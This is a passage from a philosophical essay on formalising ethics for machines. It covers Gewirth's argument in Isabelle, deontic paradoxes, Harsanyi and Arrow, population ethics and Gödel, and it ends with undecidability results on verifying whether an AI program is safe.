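The argument's moral conclusion depends mostly on the axiom that leads from good to ought. Gewirth did not state this axiom, but Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added it because the proof would not work otherwise. They describe it as the weakest missing premise they could find. They say it represents the idea of "seeking the good" and applies only to what an agent holds to be good almost by definition.

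The axiom is much stronger than they intended. In this logic, nothing can be obligatory in impossible circumstances, so O(P/Q) is true only if Q is possible. Here Q is "someone necessarily regards P as good". Given how they define necessity, that statement is true either in every world or in none. So whenever P is possible, Q has to be true in every world. The consequences are as follows:

1. Everyone necessarily regards everything possible as good.
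2. So everything possible ought to be, in circumstances that always hold.
3. Another lemma in the same formalisation says that if something ought to be in circumstances that always hold, and it could happen or not happen, then it ought to be, without qualification.
4. It could happen or not happen that nobody interferes with Anna's freedom and well-being. So it ought to be that nobody interferes, and this is Anna's right.
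5. It could equally happen or not happen that somebody does interfere with them. So it ought to be that somebody interferes.

The system therefore proves both that Anna has a right to be left alone and that somebody ought to violate it. This is not a formal contradiction, because in this logic two incompatible obligations can both hold without implying an obligation to do the impossible. That is why Nitpick could still find a model. But the system is useless to a critic, because it makes everything that might or might not happen obligatory.

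In *GewirthArgument*, the file that contains the proof, the line showing that the agent has some good purpose uses the added axiom and not the assumption that the agent is acting. No later step uses that assumption either. The same steps would therefore give rights to any individual in the system, even one that never acted and never could, although Gewirth's central aim was to derive rights from action.

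A small change to the axiom repairs this, so that something ought to be if it is possible *and* someone necessarily regards it as good. The proof then has to use the fact that the agent acts. Whoever acts is an agent from every standpoint, so from every standpoint he has some purpose he regards as good and needs freedom and well-being to achieve it. He therefore necessarily regards freedom and well-being as good, and the right follows as before. The absurd obligations no longer follow, because they relied on everything possible being good.

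The repaired axiom still assumes what many critics deny. It applies to every agent from every standpoint, so from Ben's standpoint too, whatever Anna necessarily values ought to be. An egoist would object, because he can agree that Anna needs her freedom and will resist losing it, and still see no reason to do anything about it himself. Similarly, "If you want the silver, you ought to bring a sack" is advice to the burglar and puts no duty on his neighbours to lend him one.

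Fuenmayor and Benzmüller write that the step from "I" to everyone needs no universal moral principle. That last step is purely logical, but only because the axiom has already turned each person's necessary good into something that ought to be for everybody. Benzmüller and colleagues call the issues that the computer found in Gewirth's argument "(minor)", but the need for this axiom is not minor, because without it the proof cannot get from what an agent values to what others owe him.

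The proof also falls short of what Kornai originally wanted, which was to derive the PGC from the logic alone. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, nevertheless say that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller have accomplished the formalisation, though "much remains to be done". They propose developing AI systems in a closed environment where they can operate only a theorem prover. The systems would progress from understanding formulas to word problems, then ordinary mathematics, and finally moral reasoning. The long-term aim is a system that finds the PGC so compelling that it cannot depart from it. When two principles conflict, as in disputes over abortion, Kornai and colleagues expect only proofs relative to a chosen ranking of the principles. A government and its critics could therefore each have a correct proof based on a different ranking.

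### A fault in the underlying logic

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call their version of Carmo and Jones's logic immune to the known paradoxes about duties that arise when someone breaks another duty. However, Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, shows that three of its rules together have a result he calls "patently absurd". Suppose the government ought to leave a rebel's family free, and consider the unrelated possibility that it burns down their house:

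1. The government ought to leave the family free.
2. A duty survives in any narrower range of situations where it can still be fulfilled. So it holds among the situations in which either the family is free or the house is not burned.
3. A duty within a narrow range implies a duty, across all situations, either to fulfil it or to be outside that range. So it ought to be that the family is free or the house is burned.
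4. The government imprisons the family. By the rule in line 2, it still ought to be that the family is free or the house is burned.
5. Among the situations where the family is not free, this amounts to burning the house. So the government ought to burn the house.

The same steps also prove that the government ought not to burn it. Kjos-Hanssen's *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) proves a more general version, checked in the proof assistant Lean, in which anything still possible becomes obligatory once someone breaks a duty. The result depends on four rules, all of which are in Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's formalisation.

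The proof of the PGC does not rely on this fault, but anyone who applied the PGC to a government would run into it. Once the government violated one right, the system would require it to compensate the victims, to deny them compensation and to shoot them. Kjos-Hanssen thinks the conflicting rules belong to two different ideas of obligation, and proposes keeping those ideas separate. Under the first, everything that is true in all the best available situations is obligatory. Under the second, each set of circumstances creates essentially one obligation, which is to be in one of the best situations.

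### Critics and defenders

Before anyone had formalised the argument, the philosopher Kai Nielsen wrote that Gewirth's central claim "just has to be wrong", and that the task was to find where. People reasonably reject supposed proofs that 1 = 2 in the same way, before finding the mistake. Kornai replied that a formal proof would help whoever was right by exposing any gap, and it did expose one, at the step from "good" to "ought".

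The British philosopher Bernard Williams had already objected at much the same point in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He agreed that an agent wants freedom whatever else he wants. But the agent can say that others *ought* not to take it only if he thinks of himself as laying down rules for a community of agents. Acting for a purpose does not require that, because he can simply want his freedom and defend it.

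Gewirth's defenders, chiefly the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, reply that an agent cannot stay neutral in this way. If he denies that others ought to leave him his freedom, he accepts that they may take it. He would then hold both that he must have his freedom and that it is acceptable for him to go without it.

The reply conflates what a person must have to reach a goal with what others must do for her. A chess player may know that she must keep her queen to win and still accept that her opponent may take it. She will try to stop him, but she will not accuse him of wronging her. A defender can answer that she chose to play chess and could stop, whereas nobody can stop needing freedom. That makes her need for freedom much greater than her need for the queen, but it does not explain why her need would give him a duty.

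The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre attacked the very idea of a right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he compared belief in universal human rights with belief in witches and unicorns. In *After Virtue* (1981), he argued that a claim to a right makes sense only where people have established rules for such claims, which many societies have lacked. Claiming a right elsewhere would be like presenting a cheque in a society without money. If that is true, an agent in a society without these rules could not take Gewirth's fifth step.

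A defender can answer that people may have an idea without a word for it. Even if a farmer's language has no word for "right", when a neighbour steals his seed corn he can think that the neighbour ought to leave it alone and that he is the one who has been wronged. The Isabelle definition fits this reply well because it needs only obligation and interference. MacIntyre's objection is therefore weaker than Williams's, which applies even to an agent who understands rights perfectly.

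E. J. Bond complained that Gewirth would turn wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence". Kornai accepts this and says that showing it is the whole point, because more competent machines would then restrain less competent ones. A safer reply is that an act can be both inconsistent and cruel, and the inconsistency need not be the worst thing about it. Bond's remark still counts against Kornai's plan, since many competent people have done terrible things.

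The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), which is mainly about other philosophers who derive norms from the nature of action, he imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent that lacks whatever commitment is supposed to come with agency. A shmagent who is told that its conduct is inconsistent with being an agent could reply that it is content to be a shmagent. Luca Ferrero replied in 2009 that nobody can stand outside agency to ask Enoch's question, because asking it is already an action. Enoch answers that being unable to escape agency does not give anyone a reason to meet its standards.

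Enoch may be right that agency gives nobody an ultimate reason to be moral. This matters less in a dispute over a law, because the officials who defend it are plainly acting for purposes and expect others to let them. If Gewirth's fifth step worked, they could not easily avoid the argument's conclusion. The question is more open for a machine, because its designers could build something that plans and reasons but makes no claims on its own behalf, which would leave Gewirth's argument without a starting point.

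### An argument for people who accept human rights

Beyleveld has also offered an argument that does not need the disputed step. In *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (Beyleveld, 2012), he admits that philosophers have greeted Gewirth's main claim with "widespread scepticism" and sets it aside. He relies only on the first and least controversial part of Gewirth's argument, which concerns what agents need, and adds the idea that human beings are equal in dignity and rights. In outline:

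1. Every agent needs freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose, including the exercise of any right.
2. Human beings are equal in dignity and rights.
3. So whoever accepts human rights must accept that other people have an equal right to freedom and well-being.

Beyleveld argues that anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny either that human beings are equal in dignity and rights or that they themselves are agents. The first line of argument also makes it hard to accept human rights but leave out freedom and well-being, because a right to vote or worship is little use to someone the police have locked in a cellar.

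Line 2 is a moral premise, so the argument no longer derives morality from action alone. The premise is not irrefutable either, since a convinced racist will deny it. But Beyleveld takes it from the system of human rights law that grew out of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which governments around the world profess to accept. This version may be more useful than Gewirth's original proof for arguing against a law, because the audience has already publicly accepted the premise.

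The argument does not settle how to weigh one person's freedom against another's safety, so a government could accept it and still claim that an emergency justifies taking hostages. A minister could also reject line 2 and say openly that rebels' families have less dignity than other people, but he would then have to defend that view before any court that applies a human rights treaty.

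## Ranking actions by goodness

Beyleveld's argument leaves open how much one person's freedom counts against another's safety. According to the ranking claim, a machine could settle such questions by working out which of two actions is better. It would need a relation, "at least as good as", that meets some formal conditions. Two of them are basic:

- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
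- **Completeness:** of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other.

Without transitivity, A might be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Whichever option the machine chose, another would be better.

Most actions have uncertain results, so the machine must also rank gambles. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added two axioms for this:

- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a given chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than the same chance of B, with C otherwise.
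- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

They proved that any ranking that meets all four conditions orders gambles by expected utility, as if each outcome had a number called its utility. Suppose the best outcome has utility 100 and the worst has 0. An outcome exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst then has utility 70. *Measure of Morality* (2025) notes that the axioms determine these numbers only once a zero and a unit are chosen, as with temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

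### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi used these axioms to defend utilitarianism. His theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The ranking of options for society as a whole satisfies them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, the options are equally good. (A stronger version adds that if someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the first is better.)

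The theorem concludes that the social value of an option is a weighted sum of people's utilities, *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *b*. A village of two people shows why:

| Plan | Anna's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Build a clinic | 60 | 0 |
| Build a school | 0 | 40 |
| Build both at half size | 30 | 20 |

A coin toss between the clinic and the school gives Anna an expected utility of 30 and Ben 20. The half-size plan gives them the same utilities for certain, so both are indifferent between it and the coin toss, and the two options are equally good. By the second premise, the value of the coin toss is the average of the clinic's value and the school's, so the half-size plan has that value too. The same reasoning shows that the value of every other plan must be a weighted sum of Anna's and Ben's utilities.

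If Anna's and Ben's utilities count equally, the clinic scores 60, the half-size plan 50 and the school 40. If Ben's utility counts double, the order reverses, with the school at 80, the half-size plan at 70 and the clinic at 60. Both rankings satisfy all the premises.

The theorem is fairly robust. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a ranking that violates the third premise only slightly is close to a weighted sum. The second premise is more controversial. Suppose Anna and Ben both need the only dose of a drug, and giving it to either would be equally good. Independence implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Anna, but many people would think the coin toss fairer. The economist Peter Diamond raised this problem in 1967, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists his paper among several on what the theorem implies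 for equality.

The theorem also does not determine whose utilities count. A slave society could apply it to free people alone, satisfy every premise, and get a precise formula for maximising the utility of slaveholders.

Even if everyone counts, ranking actions requires comparing one person's utility with another's. If all of Ben's numbers were multiplied by ten, they would describe his preferences equally well but make the school look far better. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), the economist Kenneth Arrow declared in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and Harsanyi argued the contrary four years later. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) finds that several rival rules amount to adding up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit they use to compare them. One of them, the Nash rule, in effect multiplies people's gains. If one law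 gives two people gains of 90 and 10 and another gives them 45 each, the first has the higher sum (100 against 90) but the second has the higher product (2,025 against 900). A machine using either rule could cite a theorem to support it.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's theorem can be correct without supporting utilitarianism, because the utilities it sums may not be amounts of welfare. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how people rank gambles. Suppose people are cautious, so that each person's utility is the square root of his or her welfare. A law that leaves two people with welfare of 50 each then scores about 14.1, while a law that leaves them with 100 and 4 scores only 12. Yet a utilitarian would prefer the second law, because it produces more total welfare.

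*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) partly answers this by combining Harsanyi's theorem with a parallel one about utilities that measure strength of preference. It proves that if both theorems hold, these utilities coincide with Harsanyi's. But it concludes that they coincide because at least one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than people usually think. Anyone who doubts that utility measures welfare therefore has a reason to reject that axiom.

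### When moral considerations disagree

Harsanyi's second premise assumes that the social ranking is already transitive and complete. Moral considerations do not always combine into such a ranking. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and three patients who need it:

| Patient | Chance of dying within a year without it | Years of life it would add | Years already waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 5 | 4 |
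| Ben | 60% | 20 | 2 |
| Carla | 30% | 15 | 6 |

It seems reasonable to favour whichever of two patients has the stronger claim on most of these considerations. This rule produces a cycle, because Anna beats Ben on urgency and waiting time, Ben beats Carla on urgency and benefit, and Carla beats Anna on benefit and waiting time.

The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in voting in the eighteenth century. Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 generalises it, and the theorem still holds if moral considerations take the place of voters. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of orderings into a complete and transitive ranking while also meeting three conditions:

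- If every consideration favours one option over another, so does the final ranking.
- The ranking of two options depends only on how the considerations order those two.
- No single consideration always decides.

Liang's *A Formalization of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* gives a proof checked by the proof assistant Lean. Other researchers had earlier checked versions in Isabelle and Mizar.

The hospital can avoid the cycle by using the amounts as well as the order. If it gives one point for each percentage point of risk, three for each added year of life and five for each year of waiting, Ben wins with 130 points to Anna's 125 and Carla's 105. If a year of waiting is worth ten points, Anna wins with 145 to Ben's 140. Points never produce a cycle, but somebody has to choose the exchange rates. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action and the Wakker–Debreu–Koopmans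 Representation Layer* (2026) uses Lean to check a theorem about when a ranking of options with several components can be reproduced by adding up a score for each component. The theorem derives the exchange rates from an existing ranking, so the hospital cannot use it to choose a ranking.

### The mere addition argument

So far the options have all involved the same people. Some laws also affect how many people will exist, such as a law that limits families to one child. The British philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) how hard it is to rank populations of different sizes. His argument compares three, in which a welfare of zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it:

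| Population | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 100 at 100 and 100 at 40 | 14,000 | 70 |
| B | 200 at 75 | 15,000 | 75 |

The argument runs:

1. A+ is at least as good as A, because it only adds people whose lives are well worth living and harms nobody.
2. B is better than A+, because it has as many people, more welfare in total and on average, and no inequality.
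3. So, by transitivity, B is better than A.

The same reasoning applies to B. If we add 200 people at 30 and then level everyone to 56.25, the result is better still. Each round doubles the population and cuts welfare by a quarter. After eight rounds there are 25,600 people at about 10, and after sixteen there are 6,553,600 people at about 1, whose lives are barely worth living. By transitivity, this last population is better than the original hundred people with excellent lives. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. His own version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), starts with at least ten billion people.

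Someone who rejects the repugnant conclusion will want to say that A is better than B. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL*, used Isabelle to check whether this is compatible with steps 1 and 2. The three claims are inconsistent if transitivity is assumed, but consistent if it is dropped or replaced with some weaker conditions, such as one that only forbids cycles in which each option is strictly better than the next. The claims can meet that condition if A and A+ are equally good, because the cycle then includes a tie.

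Parent and Benzmüller found that weakening transitivity to quasi-transitivity, which requires only "strictly better" to be transitive, also works. This result depends on one population corresponding to several possible worlds of different value, which they allow. If each population corresponds to exactly one world, then A is better than B and B is better than A+, so A must be better than A+, which contradicts step 1.

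They also tried keeping transitivity and dropping completeness, with "best" meaning that nothing is better. Isabelle's tools found the claims inconsistent in models with up to seven worlds. A proof by hand then showed that the claims can be consistent only if there is an endless series of better and better worlds.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

A critic can block Parfit's argument by denying that adding people with good lives never makes things worse. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that weaker assumptions cause similar trouble. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, uses five conditions:

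- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
- **Non-extreme priority:** raising enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent lives can make up for a slight loss to one person.
- **Non-elitism:** raising enough worse-off people can make up for a slight loss to one better-off person, if they all end up at the same level.
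- **Weak non-sadism:** there is some number of miserable lives such that adding them is never better than adding any number of people with good lives.
- **Weak quality addition:** there is some number of miserable lives such that adding enough excellent lives to a population is at least as good as adding those miserable lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

No transitive ranking satisfies all five. In Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, the proof takes only a few lines. Let lives at levels 1, 2 and 3 be barely worth living:

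1. Start with some people who have excellent lives and others at level 3.
2. Make some of the people at level 3 miserable and raise enough of the rest to excellent lives. By non-extreme priority, the result is at least as good.
3. Replace the miserable people with a huge number of people at levels 1 and 2. By weak non-sadism, the result is at least as good.
4. Bring everyone to level 2. By non-elitism, the result is at least as good, because so many people rise from level 1.
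5. Raise everyone to level 3. By egalitarian dominance, the result is better.

So a large enough population at level 3 is better than the population in step 1, however many excellent lives the step 1 population contained. Applying non-extreme priority again makes some of the people at level 3 miserable, and the result violates weak quality addition.

Thomas also found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof. Arrhenius had allowed the number of miserable lives in the last condition to vary with the population they are added to. The argument only works if the number is the same for every population, so the condition has to be slightly stronger, as in the list above. The fix is small, but the error matters to anyone who hopes for irrefutable ethics. Arrhenius had published two versions of the proof, and a proof assistant would catch this kind of mistake.

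Each way out has a drawback. Ranking populations by total welfare violates weak quality addition. A hundred people at 100 have a total of 10,000, while a hundred tormented people at −100 and 20,001 people at 1 have a total of 10,001, so the second population ranks higher. Some philosophers accept the milder repugnant conclusion. Huemer, in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that the intuition against it is among the best candidates for revision. But it is harder to accept that a world with a hundred tormented people could be better merely because it also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living.

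*Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) points out that ranking by average welfare blocks the mere addition argument at its first step, since A+ has a lower average than A. But this ranking violates weak non-sadism. Adding one tormented person at −100 to the hundred people in A lowers the average to about 98, while adding a hundred people at 40 lowers it to 70, so creating the tormented person ranks higher.

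Some philosophers reject the background assumption that a finite number of slight losses can turn an excellent life into a miserable one. They rank goods such as love and autonomy above any amount of mild pleasure, which lets them keep all five conditions. But the contradiction returns in choices involving risk, because a slight increase in the chance of a miserable life can serve as a slight loss.

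Giving up transitivity doesn't solve the problem either. Arrhenius reports that he has rebuilt such theorems without transitivity, as theorems about what people ought to choose, and that they lead to a situation where every available action is forbidden. Simply allowing gaps in the ranking doesn't help, because the theorem doesn't assume that the ranking is complete.

*Impossible Ethics* considers whether these results count against moral realism, and quotes the suggestion that if morality is only a tool, the best tool might be an inconsistent one. Even if an inconsistent morality worked well for people, it would be useless to a machine that reasons by proof in classical logic, because the machine could use it to prove that every law is just.

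### Infinitely many generations

If the future contains infinitely many generations, adding up welfare no longer works. A future in which every generation has a welfare of 2 is plainly better than one in which every generation has 1, but both totals are infinite. Giving less weight to later generations can make the totals finite, but then the ranking is no longer impartial.

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, asks for a complete and transitive ranking of futures with two properties. Swapping the welfare of any two generations must not change a future's rank, and a future in which every generation is better off must rank higher. The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that such rankings exist. He started with a partial ranking that covers only the clear cases and extended it to the rest using the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that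 infinitely many arbitrary choices have been made even if nobody can state a rule for making them.

Zame proved that when welfare can take any value between 0 and 1, the existence of such a ranking cannot be proved from the axioms that suffice for almost all of economics and classical analysis. Zame also proved that nobody can define a particular ranking and prove, even with the axiom of choice, that it has the required properties, so a programmer has no such ranking to install in a machine.

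In *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, Lauwers (2009) proved a similar result by a different method. It holds even if each generation's welfare can only be 0 or 1, provided that a gain for infinitely many generations counts as an improvement when nobody loses. Lauwers cites the mathematician Hermann Weyl's comparison of such existence proofs to news of a treasure without its location. Here, mathematicians also know that nobody will ever find an explicit ordering.

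These proofs also needed correcting. Greinecker and Nielsen's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction* gives a counterexample to one of Zame's preliminary theorems. That theorem implied that an impartial ranking must leave almost all pairs of futures tied or unranked. Zame's main theorems still hold.

An explicit ranking becomes possible if fewer changes have to count as improvements. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) require that a future must count as better if no generation is worse off and all but finitely many are better off. If the possible levels of welfare are 1, 2, 3 and so on, their rule ranks the future with fewer generations at level 1 as better. If those numbers are equal and finite, it compares the numbers at level 2, then level 3.

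The rule is explicit, but few people would want a government to follow it. Under this rule, a future in which one generation is at level 1 and all the rest are at level one million is worse than one in which every generation is at level 2. If infinitely many generations are at level 1 in both futures, the two futures tie, even if all the other generations are at level 2 in one and at level one million in the other.

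None of this has to be a problem for someone arguing against the Hostage Decree. If the decree and its repeal would affect only finitely many people differently, a machine can compare what happens to those people and ignore everyone else. This method can't compare some other pairs of futures, so it gives only a partial ranking.

### Options that nobody can rank

Some options may be impossible to rank even when only a few people are involved and all the information is available. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, imagines a man called Ashraf who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After all the reasoning he can do, Ashraf may conclude that neither choice is at least as good as the other.

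The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called such options incommensurable. The usual argument that they are not equal relies on a small improvement. If saving Nineveh were as good as saving the thousand people, saving a thousand and one would have to be better than saving Nineveh. But Ashraf may find that comparison just as hard. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that in some such cases the options can still be compared, because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A sceptic can say that one option is better and Ashraf doesn't know which. The argument from small improvements does not rule this out, since a person who can't tell which of two heavy boxes weighs more still won't be able to tell after a gram is added to one of them.

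Sen separates the problem of ranking options from that of measuring them in a common unit. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them without such a unit. Ranking depends on whether we can put one option above the other by reasoning.

Sen's main reply to the difficulties of ranking is that people seldom need a complete ranking. Adam Smith, Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft all argued for abolishing slavery. Smith would probably have given markets a larger role afterwards than Wollstonecraft wanted, but the three could agree that ending slavery would be an improvement without settling that question or agreeing on what a perfectly just society would be. Kamm reports in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that Sen compares this to art, where a person can judge a particular Picasso worse than a particular Van Gogh without knowing what the perfect picture would look like.

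The reply works well against the demand for completeness. It doesn't remove Arrhenius's contradiction, but it suggests a way to cope with it. Someone can hold that B is better than A+ and decline to rank either against A, which blocks the argument for the repugnant conclusion at its first step. They must then give up the claim that adding people with good lives is at least as good as not adding them.

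### How a machine can choose with a partial ranking

Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it cannot tell which is better. In Sen's version, the ass dies because it insists on an optimal choice, even though each haystack is maximal and better than starving.

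A machine could apply this to the Hostage Decree. Suppose a panel scores three responses to a rebel's escape from 0 to 10:

| Response | Freedom | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Imprison the rebel's family | 1 | 8 |
| Search for the rebel with warrants | 6 | 7 |
| Offer a reward | 9 | 5 |

The decree scores highest on safety, so neither alternative beats it on both counts. If the machine condemned only options that some alternative beats on every count, it could not condemn the decree. It could not condemn slavery either, because slavery was good for slaveholders.

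The machine can do better by considering which trade-offs people are willing to defend. Let *w* be the weight on safety and 1 − *w* the weight on freedom. Searching beats the decree whenever *w* is below 5/6, or about 83 per cent, and the reward beats it whenever *w* is below 8/11, or about 73 per cent. Searching beats the reward only when *w* is above 60 per cent. Suppose the members of a parliament all choose weights between 30 and 70 per cent. The procedure is then:

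1. Count one option as better than another only if it scores higher on every weight in that range.
2. Remove every option that some other available option beats.
3. Choose any of those that remain, by lot or by asking people.

The machine rules out the decree and may recommend either the search or the reward. The members may disagree about which of these is better but still agree that both are better than taking hostages. A minister who puts 90 per cent of the weight on safety can still defend the decree, but he must then accept almost any loss of freedom for a small gain in safety, including for his own family. He can also dispute the scores, which are moral and factual judgements, like the exchange rates for the kidney.

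The procedure needs a further rule for a series of choices. Suppose the machine has arranged a generous reward, which is slightly better than the ordinary one, and cannot rank either reward against a search. It may switch from the generous reward to the search, and later from the search to the ordinary reward. Each switch is permissible by itself, but together they leave the machine with a worse reward than it started with. It can prevent this by keeping a record of the options it has given up and never choosing anything worse than one of them.

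A partial ranking also cannot by itself show that a law is unjust. Estlund observes in *Just and Juster* that if people only want to choose the more just of the available options, it matters only whether the alternatives to slavery are more just, not whether slavery is unjust. Likewise, the machine's proof that searching is better than taking hostages does not show that taking hostages is unjust. The machine cannot call a law unjust whenever a better one is available, because a speed limit that is slightly too low would then be unjust. It needs another axiom to define where injustice begins, such as a right that no law may violate.

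## Applying the system to real cases

Suppose the critic of the Hostage Decree has chosen axioms and a logic that can handle conflicting duties, and asks a machine to apply them. The axioms may not settle every question the machine faces, people may be unable to confirm that it works as intended, the calculation may take too long, or the formal premises may misdescribe the law. Famous theorems bear on the first three problems, but misdescription is the most likely to ruin an argument against a law.

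### Questions the axioms cannot answer

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that some systems can never be complete, in the sense of proving or disproving every statement in their language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, his first theorem, in its modern form, applies to any system that meets three conditions:

- The system is consistent.
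- A mechanical procedure can tell whether any given statement is one of its axioms.
- The system can carry out a certain amount of whole-number arithmetic, with both addition and multiplication.

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about proofs. He then constructed a statement G that amounts to "There is no proof of G in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G.

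Consistency alone does not rule out the system disproving G, as transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) points out in *Incompleteness is beyond the logic of provability*. A consistent system might wrongly prove that a proof of G exists, without containing one. Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption to exclude this. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser avoided that assumption by using a different statement, roughly "For every proof of this statement there is a shorter disproof".

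The philosopher Elad Uzan applies Gödel's incompleteness result to machines in *The incompleteness of ethics*, a 2025 essay in Aeon. The essay's opening appears in (Roughly) Daily's *This incompleteness is all we have*. Uzan compares ethical theories with physical ones. A utilitarian derives particular duties from the principle that people should maximise well-being, just as Newton derived predictions from a few laws of motion. A machine could make such derivations in complicated cases. But Uzan asks whether there could be true ethical propositions that no machine can prove, and argues that Gödel's result has "deep consequences for ethics".

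The consequences seem small, because many useful systems don't meet the condition about arithmetic. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, writes that no formal system of mathematics can ever be complete. That is true of any system meant to cover all of mathematics, but a moral system can work with much less. The critic's three-line argument uses no arithmetic. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of whole numbers with addition alone is complete, and Alfred Tarski showed in 1948 that the theory of real numbers is complete even with multiplication. Both theories also have a procedure that settles every question in their language. Tarski's result doesn't conflict with Gödel's, because the language of his theory can't define the set of whole numbers.

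The comparison of responses to a rebel's escape can be expressed in Tarski's theory. If *w* is the weight on safety, searching with warrants scores 7*w* + 6(1 − *w*) and the decree scores 8*w* + 1(1 − *w*). Tarski's procedure can determine whether searching scores higher for every *w* between 0.3 and 0.7, and it can do the same for any comparison of this kind, however many measures and weights it has.

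A system that reasoned about whole numbers in general would be incomplete, but G, the statement that Gödel constructed, is about numbers, not right and wrong. A contrived law could make a moral question depend on it. Suppose a statute orders a prisoner's release if G is true and forbids it otherwise, and the only relevant moral axiom is that the government ought to follow the statute. The system then cannot work out whether the government ought to release him. A parliament is unlikely to pass such a statute. The gaps that matter in practice are ordinary ones, like the critic's lack of any axiom about curfews, and he can fill them by adding axioms.

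He could even add G as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Gödel's theorem concerns what one particular system can prove, and that any statement is provable in some other system. The enlarged system will have a new unprovable statement, so the process never ends, but nobody has to finish it before judging a decree. The usual axioms of arithmetic are also incomplete, and Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is still valid.

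Gödel's second theorem is a bigger problem than the first for anyone who wants an irrefutable morality. A consistent system that contains slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires cannot prove its own consistency. A government could therefore object that the machine cannot rule out, from its axioms alone, that they contradict each other. The law's critic can answer with a proof from outside the system, as Fuenmayor and Benzmüller did when they found a model of their axioms for Gewirth's argument. A proof from inside the system would offer little assurance, because an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including that it is consistent.

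### Whether anyone can check the machine

Suppose a court wants an inspection program that can read the code of any AI and report whether it would ever order the police to take hostages. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explain why no such program could be right every time. Their argument runs as follows, with hostage-taking as the forbidden output:

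1. Suppose the inspector gives a correct answer, "safe" or "unsafe", for every program.
2. A programmer writes a program called Contrary, which runs the inspector on Contrary's own code.
3. If the answer is "safe", Contrary orders the police to take hostages, so the answer was wrong.
4. If the answer is "unsafe", Contrary never orders any such thing, so the answer was wrong again.

Programs can reproduce their own code, so step 2 is possible and the inspector cannot exist. Rice's theorem (1953) generalizes this result. If a property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property.

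Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, doubts that Rice's theorem covers morality. The theorem concerns what a program outputs, but whether a program is moral may also depend on how it produces that output. Fox imagines a driverless bus carrying twenty schoolchildren. It has less than a second to choose between going over a 400-metre cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car full of elderly people. A program that always found the right answer but took an hour would not be moral. If speed matters, Rice's theorem does not apply, and Fox concludes that whether a general test for moral machines is possible is an open question.

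Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but a general test is still impossible even if programs must answer quickly. Given any program P, we can build a second program that responds to a question *n* letters long by running P for *n* steps. If P has stopped by then, the second program orders the police to take hostages. Otherwise, it orders nothing. The second program always answers promptly, and some question will produce the forbidden order if and only if P eventually stops. A test for programs that are both prompt and harmless would therefore reveal whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

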